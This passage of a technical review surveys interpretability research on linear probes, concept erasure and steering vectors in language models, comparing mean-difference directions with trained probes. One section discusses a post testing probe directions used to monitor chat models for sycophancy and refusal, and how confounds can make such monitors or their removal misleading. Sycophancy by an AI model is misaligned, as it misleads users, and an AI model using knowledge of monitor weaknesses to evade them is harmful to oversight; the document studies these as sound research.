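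Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model on each task, four times each. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. On the multi-class tasks, refitted probes also recovered after Jiang deleted every direction in the original probe's weight matrix.

Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores a concept y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if it also uses the first coordinate, even though y is still in the hidden state, and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though the model depends on y. The effect on performance therefore doesn't show whether the model depends on the concept.

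Jiang concludes that deleting a single direction is not a test of necessity. That is right for a trained probe's direction, which is a filter, but too broad for a mean difference, which is a pattern. In Jiang's example, Δμ is parallel to (1, 1), so removing it deletes both copies. By the LEACE theorem, a single removal of Δμ would also have made parity unreadable to every linear probe on the fitting data.

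Jiang instead used INLP to delete a whole subspace, which could include up to 256 of the 768 dimensions. The next table shows the share of above-chance accuracy lost by two pretrained models fine-tuned on the tasks: Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which updates a running state instead of using attention. For example, a model that falls from 99% to 64% on a yes-or-no task loses 35 of its 49 points above chance, or 0.71.

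| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | Refitted probe after | Cost, probe subspace | Cost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia | 98% | 54% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 98% | 64% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia | 99% | 42% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 99% | 49% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

For parity, deleting the subspace did far more harm than deleting a random one of the same size. Deleting the single probe direction had lowered Pythia's performance by at most 0.04 at any layer and barely affected Mamba's, so those earlier near-zero results were misleading. For bracket depth, the comparison is weaker because deleting a random third of the dimensions was already harmful, especially in Pythia.

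The erasure was also incomplete in 12 of the 16 training runs in the table, where INLP used up its 256 directions before probe accuracy fell to chance (50% for parity and 9% for bracket depth). The damage varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. Jiang treats the measured damage as a lower bound on what a complete erasure would cause. This holds only if the deletion harmed nothing but the concept, and the LEACE theorem suggests that INLP deleted much more than it needed to. Comparing with a random subspace may not fully correct for this, because INLP may select directions along which the hidden states vary more. For single directions, Jiang also used random controls with matched variance, and a similar control for whole subspaces would make the comparison more convincing.

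In these experiments, the concept is also the answer the model has to output. Jiang erased parity at or near the last layers, just before the model outputs it, so a large drop in performance is unsurprising. A truth probe at the middle layers of a chat model is a different case, because truth is only one of many things that could affect the reply.

In one run of the four-layer Mamba, INLP erased parity at the last layer with 23 directions. A refitted probe fell to 51%, but the model's accuracy didn't change. Only normalisation and the output layer come after this point, so the model had no later layers in which to recover the information. Either the normalisation step made a non-linear trace readable, or the refitted probe missed a signal that the output layer could use. A probe that fails after removal therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

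### The best layer to read and the most harmful layer to change

Jiang also deleted the probe's own direction, one layer at a time. For bracket depth, the layer with the most accurate probe was never the layer where the deletion did the most harm. The table numbers layers from 0.

| Model | Layers | Most accurate probe | Cost there | Most harmful deletion | Cost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | Layer 11 | 0.19 | Layer 7 | 0.30 |
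| Pythia-410M | 24 | Layer 22 | 0.04 | Layer 9 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | Layer 23 | 0.01 | Layer 19 | 0.46 |

The largest effects of deletion have standard deviations of about 0.2 across four runs, so the exact layers where they occur are uncertain. Each deletion also removes only one direction, and a refitted probe can still read the concept afterward. The results therefore show where the model is sensitive to losing one direction, which may not be where it relies on the concept most.

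Ties in probe accuracy make the choice of layer even less reliable. In the small models, the bracket-depth probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on chance differences between runs. In the four-layer Mamba, two runs selected layer 2, where deletion reduced performance by 0.12 to 0.14, and two selected layer 3, where it caused no reduction. Averaging the four runs would make this difference look like variation between models, although most of it came from comparing different layers. Jiang avoids this problem by using the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the highest.

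Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT. When the words were visible, probes could read the coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11.

### Which features change Gemma's answers

Tiwari and colleagues removed their whole truth direction from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model's answer then switched between "True" and "False" for 18.1% of the statements, so the direction affects some of its answers.

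To find which SAE features were responsible, they ranked the features by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the output was to them. They measured sensitivity by taking the difference between the "True" and "False" logits and averaging the size of its gradient with respect to each feature's activation. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, when chance would give fewer than one. The overlap was similar for the top 16, 50 and 200.

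Deleting a feature means subtracting its contribution fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. In a stricter test, features were selected on half of the statements and deleted on the other half. Deleting shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones, so the difference between shared and probe-only features was much smaller than in the first test.

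One objection is that the selection method itself produced this difference. The shared features were required to have a large estimated effect on the output, based on the gradient, and the probe-only group excluded such features. Palit and colleagues' deletions have the same problem. However, selecting by gradient didn't guarantee a large effect. Removing the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features most aligned with the probe.

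This is probably because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change, but deletion removes the feature's whole activation. Deleting a feature with a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0 does nothing, while deleting one with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 20 changes the output by about 10. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared features work better because they are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures how active a feature is.

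The objection does not apply to the 16 features with the highest learned weights for reproducing the probe's scores, because that selection did not use the model's output. Deleting them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the features chosen by alignment alone. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it makes the title, *Decodability is not Causality*, sound too general. In this model, the features that make up most of the score do affect the answers, but ranking features by alignment fails to find them.

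Tiwari and colleagues also claim that the shared features account for two thirds of the truth direction's effect, since 16 of them changed 12.1% of the answers and the whole direction changed 18.1%. But deleting the shared features moved the probe's score by only about 5%, whereas removing the direction eliminates the score. The 54 shared features also changed more answers than the whole direction did. Most of the shared features' effect therefore probably comes from the parts of them that do not lie along w.

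It is also unclear how much these changes have to do with truth. In a sample of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710. Deleting 16 shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Features that simply make one answer more likely could produce this pattern, as with Yu and colleagues' cones. Counting the changes separately for true and false statements would help settle this.

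### Detecting, steering and silencing

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the removal test to directions meant for monitoring chat models. It tests whether a direction detects a behaviour, whether subtracting a multiple of the direction steers the model away from the behaviour, and whether projecting the direction out of the residual stream stops the behaviour. The post compares mean-difference vectors with logistic probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for refusal.

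For sycophancy in Llama-3, the mean-difference vector and the logistic direction both detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and subtracting either one reduced sycophancy. Projecting out the mean-difference vector also reduced it, but projecting out the logistic direction had no clear effect. This would be expected if the logistic direction is a filter, and projecting it out leaves most of the class difference in the activations. Without refitting a probe after the projection, though, we can't conclude that the model didn't use the information.

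The results for refusal varied between models, and the mean-difference vector was not always the better choice. The post attributes the vector's failures to confounds such as sentence length or formality. These failures are consistent with the LEACE theorem, because the theorem guarantees equal means only on the texts used to compute Δμ, and a confounded set of texts can give the wrong Δμ.

The four Tokyo sentences show how this can happen. The flawed truth direction (1, 3), which mostly detected "not", came from true affirmative sentences and false negated ones. Removing it makes those two kinds of sentence identical. But along the remaining direction, (3, −1), the four sentences score as follows:

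| Sentence | Label | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | 0 |
| Tokyo is not in Japan | false | 0 |
| Tokyo is in Poland | false | −6 |
| Tokyo is not in Poland | true | 6 |

If the tie counts as half, the AUROC for truth is 0.875, higher than the removed direction's 0.75. A model that relied on truth could therefore still do so, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that truth didn't matter to it.

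The post proposes checking for such confounds by removing the direction in which hidden states vary most within a class, recomputing the mean difference from rescaled states, and measuring the cosine between the new vector and the original. For sycophancy, the cosine was 1.00, so the correction did not change the direction. The post proposes keeping the original vector if the cosine is at least 0.80, using the corrected one otherwise, and then testing whether projecting out the chosen vector changes the behaviour.

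Across 22 cases, the rule selected a direction that suppressed the behaviour in 17 and gave a warning in the other 5. The author chose the threshold after seeing these cases, so the success rate on new ones could be lower, and reports being least confident in the claim that the rule can be used for other behaviours. The direction with the most variation within a class could also carry part of the concept, so removing it could weaken the vector. Recomputing Δμ on texts that balance the suspected confound would be a more direct test.

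## Adding the direction to change behaviour

Removing a direction tests whether a model needs what lies along it. Steering tests whether moving the hidden state along a direction is enough to change the output. The researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + αw

and lets the model continue from h′. A larger α gives a stronger push. If a push towards truth makes a model label false statements as true, the later layers respond to movement along w. It doesn't follow that the model relies on w when it reads ordinary text, because the push may create a hidden state that no text would produce. A failed push is also ambiguous, since w may be a filter and not a pattern.

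### Why a good probe can be a weak push

In the two-coordinate example, the discriminant (1, −1.6) is a better readout of the concept than the mean difference Δμ = (2, 0). Suppose a behaviour depends only on x₁. Adding a vector of length 1 along Δμ raises x₁ by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along the discriminant, (0.53, −0.85), raises x₁ by 0.53 and so has 53% of the effect. This fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

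Pushing 1.89 times as hard makes up the difference, but it also lowers x₂ by 1.6. If x₂ reflects the length of a review, this also changes anything in the model that depends on length. The push also moves x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, although they tend to rise together in real texts. If the behaviour depended on x₁ − 1.6x₂ instead, pushing along the discriminant would work better. The best direction for steering therefore depends on the later layers and can't be determined from the probe's accuracy.

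### Early evidence from truth directions

Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction in LLaMA-2 models. They showed a model a few statements about Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement without a label. They added a truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. An effect of 0 means the labels didn't change. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

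The table gives the effect of turning false into true, then of turning true into false.

| Source of the direction | 13B, logistic probe | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic probe | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
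| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons with the four sets of factual statements, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

Part of this advantage may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's score. In the two-coordinate example, this rule gives a push of (2, 0) for the mean difference and (0.56, −0.90) for the discriminant. The second push is about half as long and raises x₁ by only 28% as much.

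The last row of the table shows that changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction also doesn't establish which concept the direction represents. The directions in that row came from non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference from this text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so adding a direction for probable text could look like adding one for truth.

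### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker removed the problem of length by comparing pushes that disturb unrelated text equally. For each push, they measured the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences:

K = average of Σ_v p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p_T(v)]

Here p₀(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities of next token v without and with the push. K is 0 if the push leaves every prediction unchanged. The limit for K, set separately for each model and concept, is between 0.0013 and 0.0028. Changing a 50–50 choice between two tokens to 53–47 gives a K of 0.0018, so these pushes are gentle.

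In LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, they tested the family of directions w_λ, which ranges from the discriminant to Δμ. They added each direction from the last token of the prompt onward. For truthfulness, they measured how much this changed the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

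The next table shows the values of λ whose results were within one standard error of the best. The last column compares the push at λ = τ, where detection is generally near its best, with a push along Δμ.

| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | 21% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 25% |
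| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 64% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 76% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 100% |

In all six cases, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to Δμ than those that worked best for detection. For truthfulness, no direction steered clearly better than Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ (99% to 111% of its effect), and a direction between the two steered better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose this direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, its effect was 27% to 56% larger than Δμ's.

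These changes are moderate. Pushing along Δμ typically multiplied the likelihood ratio of the true answer to the best false one by 1.4 to 1.8, which may not be enough to change the model's answer. Sadeghi and Becker also varied the limit on K from a quarter to four times its original value. The order of the directions stayed fairly stable, and the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond. But K measures disruption only on neutral sentences, so two pushes with the same K could disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

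The cosine argument from the two-coordinate example explains most of the pattern. If only the component along Δμ changes the behaviour, the ratio of w_λ's effect to Δμ's should equal the cosine between them times the ratio of the push strengths that the limit on K allows. For truthfulness and sentiment together, this prediction correlated with the measured effects across the family at 0.91 to 1.00. At the probe end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, while the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ.

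The prediction was too low for intermediate sentiment directions in LLaMA and Qwen, where movement perpendicular to Δμ must also have helped. It was also too low for Gemma, because Δμ has a large component unrelated to the concept, which lowers the cosines. Moving activations along Gemma's Δμ still had an effect, although that direction detects truthfulness poorly.

### Different layers and matched texts

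Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. The best directions for steering were closer to Δμ than the best directions for detection in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges of best directions overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where Δμ did not steer the model towards truth at all.

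The choice of layer mattered much more for steering than for reading. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering along Δμ raised the answer margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but by only 0.011 at layer 28. This comparison is approximate because the limits on K differed between layers, but a concept can evidently remain readable at a layer where steering has little effect.

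The main experiment also had a possible flaw, because it estimated directions from one kind of text and used them to steer the model on another. For sentiment, the probe excerpts were much longer than those in the steering prompts. For truthfulness, the steering prompts began with an instruction that the probe texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control that used the same text format for estimating directions and for steering.

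The separation held in all six cases under the control, but the relative effects changed. For sentiment, the push at λ = τ fell to between 22% and 54% of the effect of Δμ. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The finding that a sentiment probe steers about as well as Δμ therefore depends heavily on the texts. The fall in LLaMA may exaggerate the contrast, though, because its best probe for reading was no longer at λ = τ but at 32τ.

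In Gemma, the effect of the truthfulness push at λ = τ rose from 64% to 130% of the effect of Δμ because the effect of Δμ fell more, from 0.56 to 0.19, while the push's fell from about 0.36 to 0.25. Besides changing the match between texts, the control removed the instruction for truthfulness and shortened the probe texts for sentiment.

### Making a model say "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tested steering on actual replies. They used the factual questions from their test of the unanswerable-question probe. They steered each model along the mean difference between questions it never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if the model repeated it in at least four.

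| Increase in "I don't know" replies, percentage points | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wrong answers | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident wrong answers | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain wrong answers, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The random direction had the same K, so general disruption explains only a small part of the effect in LLaMA and Gemma, and under a third in Qwen. The push mostly changed answers that were already unstable, and it rarely corrected them, even when one of the model's other attempts had been right. In Qwen and Gemma, the best probe direction worked almost as well as the mean difference, so the gap between the two was smaller for this concept than for truthfulness.

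### Carrying a push into another model

Sadeghi and Becker also used their linear maps between models to transfer pushes. If M is the map from model A to model B, a push along Δμ in A becomes a push along MΔμ in B. They scaled MΔμ to length 1 and compared its effect in B with the effect of B's own mean difference at the same K.

The transferred pushes had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own push. In 11 of 12 combinations of model pair and concept, this share was smaller than the share of above-chance AUROC that the transferred probe kept. When the probe was measured by the distance between the class averages instead, it still kept the larger share in nine of the 12.

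As with probes, transfer between models could fail with the wrong conversion. When Gemma's Δμ was converted as if it were a probe, its effect in each of the other two models was between −13% and 7% of the effect of that model's own Δμ. When it was converted as a direction to be added, its effect was 62% to 81%.

These results suggest that the three models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. However, the maps came from neutral text and predicted the concept texts less well, which could have weakened the transferred pushes. The 12 cases also share three models, so they aren't independent. Nine of them were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

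A mean difference transferred from another model can also change behaviour without resembling the target model's own. For sentiment, the mean differences transferred from LLaMA and Qwen to Gemma had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own, although their cosines with it were −0.02 and −0.17 (not necessarily in that order). The unrelated component of Gemma's mean difference probably lowers the cosine here too, without weakening the effect.

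### Why the same push works in one context and fails in another

Even a direction that steers well on average may fail on a particular text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push v into three factors. They measured a concept by the total probability of next tokens that express it. If r is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and the matrix J gives the rate at which each logit changes as h moves, then

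change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors work as follows:

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is large if the push changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. Raising all logits equally would leave every probability unchanged.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 at P = 0.5 and about 0.03 at P = 0.001, so with the other factors equal, the same push does about a sixteenth as much in the second case.
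- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over others, and negative if it suppresses them.

Shafran and Geva tested mean-difference pushes for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with contexts where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, a push could suppress the concept it was meant to strengthen. For very small pushes, these results follow from the formula, so the experiment mainly shows that the approximation still works for the larger pushes they used.

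Most of the model's sensitivity lay in roughly 23 to 47 directions per context, about 1% of the dimensions of the hidden state. The direction that best promoted a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosines below 0.2, so a fixed w can only be a compromise between them.

The effect of a push also depends on the token where it is applied, and the best token for reading a concept isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. Shafran and Geva gave a model the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed it towards "green". The alignment was 0.14 at the final token and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word, although the final token had higher capacity.

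Mean-difference vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes of the same length. This is consistent with probes putting weight on directions that help cancel noise. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes" whose weights were restricted to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. The median improvement in a combined score for concept presence and fluency ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma.

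Median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. This raises the error rate by about half, though the paper calls the loss small. The causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, Δμ, which is much easier to compute, so anyone who needs only a steering direction can probably start with Δμ.

### Pushes in the wrong direction

Adding a mean-difference vector can work on average and still fail on many individual texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average, the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

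Agreement between training pairs and separation of the two classes along Δμ both predicted which datasets would work. Each pair contained the same question with the intended and the opposite answer, and gave one difference between hidden states. Pairs agree when their differences have a high cosine with the mean difference. For example, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a mean of (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. Datasets with higher cosines had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

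Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates the model's representation of a behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Differences that point in many directions also have a shorter mean, so steering may have been weaker on these datasets. Weaker steering could explain a small average effect, but it doesn't readily explain why so many questions moved the wrong way.

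In the less steerable datasets, a discriminant separated the training states completely, even where the classes overlapped along Δμ. With only 1,000 training states in 4,096 dimensions, complete separation was almost guaranteed, so it is little evidence that the concepts were easier to read than to steer. Testing the discriminant on new questions would make the comparison meaningful.

Braun compared seven ways of preparing the training texts, some of which added instructions or worked examples to the prompts. None worked consistently better than the others, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Yet the resulting vectors for the same behaviour had average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Quite different directions can therefore have similar average effects, so successful steering doesn't show that w is the model's only direction for a concept.

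### Answers that a probe can read but the model doesn't give

If a model has information that it doesn't use in its answer, adding a direction to its activations might correct the answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested this in chat models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using causal questions that contradict common sense, such as a prompt describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A logistic probe at the last token of the prompt, trained only on questions that agreed with common sense, recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes/no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

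Probes trained on shuffled labels did 30 to 36 percentage points worse, and Ding and Zhang conclude that visible causal words alone don't explain the gap. They also applied the model's output layer directly to the intermediate hidden states, which gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time. A trained probe could therefore read the information before the output layer could turn it into the right answer.

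They then looked for a direction that controlled the answer in Qwen2.5-7B. They paired each question with a version that swapped cause and effect, and took the main direction of the differences between the paired hidden states. Deleting this direction at layer 27 reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96%. Deleting a random direction had almost no effect, and LEACE, which removes the linearly readable label, reduced the divergence by 22%. The main direction therefore probably contained more than the yes/no label that the probe read.

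Moving the hidden state along the same direction hardly helped, changing the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 percentage points even with a shift of two standard deviations. Ding and Zhang treat this as a failure to detect an effect with a small sample, and don't claim that the direction has no effect.

Replacing the whole hidden state did change answers. The test used 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Replacing the last token's state at layer 27 with the state from a matched question that agreed with common sense led the model to answer 57.1% of them correctly. The paper interprets this as evidence that the full state contains enough information to correct the answer.

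This result is weaker than it appears because Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so replacing the final token's state at layer 27 leaves at most one layer of computation and largely copies the other question's prediction. With yes/no questions, copying answers unrelated to the correct ones would fix about half of the errors. The late layer also limits what we can conclude from the failed attempt to change answers by adding the direction, because little computation was left to turn the readable information into an answer. Repeating both tests at several earlier layers would show whether the model could still use this information there.

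### The subspace illusion

Adding a direction can also change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can work through a normally inactive pathway. Their argument concerns subspace patching, which replaces a hidden state's component along a direction with the corresponding component from another text.

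For example, suppose a model stores a concept with strength x as h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first entry varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. The second entry could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third entry both varies with the concept and affects the output, so a text with x = 1 gives an output of 1.

Now suppose we replace the component along v = (1, 1, 0) with the one from a text where x = 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. This makes v look like the direction the model uses for the concept, even though the third entry hasn't changed. The component along v differs between the texts because of the first entry, which the model doesn't read, and the patch changes the output through the inactive second entry.

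Removing the component along v can mislead in the same way. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as if the concept were absent. The model therefore may not normally use the direction, even if steering and removal give consistent results.

Makelov and colleagues found illusions of this kind in factual recall and in a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. They also described a case where patching identified a direction that the model did use, and they did not conclude that all subspace interventions are unreliable.

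Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it may reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

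The example shows why a direction shouldn't be rejected just because part of it has no effect. The mean difference in the example is parallel to (1, 0, 1), so it has a component along the unread first entry. But patching along it changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5), which is the model's real hidden state for x = 5. The problem with v is that it changes the inactive entry, which never varies in ordinary text.

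For the same reason, an exact mean difference can't contain a component that is constant across all texts, whereas a vector trained only to change the output can. A mean difference can still contain a confound, though, and a large enough α can still push the hidden state outside its normal range.

### Controls for a steering experiment

Patching the parts of a direction separately can reveal an inactive pathway. In the example, patching only the first entry has no effect because nothing uses it, and patching only the second has no effect because it is 0 in both texts. Patching the third changes the output from 1 to 5. In a real model, one can also add the direction while holding the components that normally carry the concept at their original values. If adding the direction still has its full effect, it must work through another pathway.

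It also helps to compare the scores after a push with those of real texts. If true statements score between 2 and 6, the effect of pushing a false statement's score to 30 is weak evidence of how the model normally represents truth. But a state with a normal score along w can still have unusual values in other directions, as the state (3, 2, 1) does.

Adding random directions with the same side effect shows how much of a change comes from general disruption, as in the test with "I don't know" replies. This control can't rule out a confound such as text probability. Testing for that confound requires its own direction, estimated from texts that vary in probability but not in truth. For yes/no tasks, reversing the instruction, as suggested for Yu and colleagues' cones, can also distinguish a push towards truth from a push towards the word "Yes".
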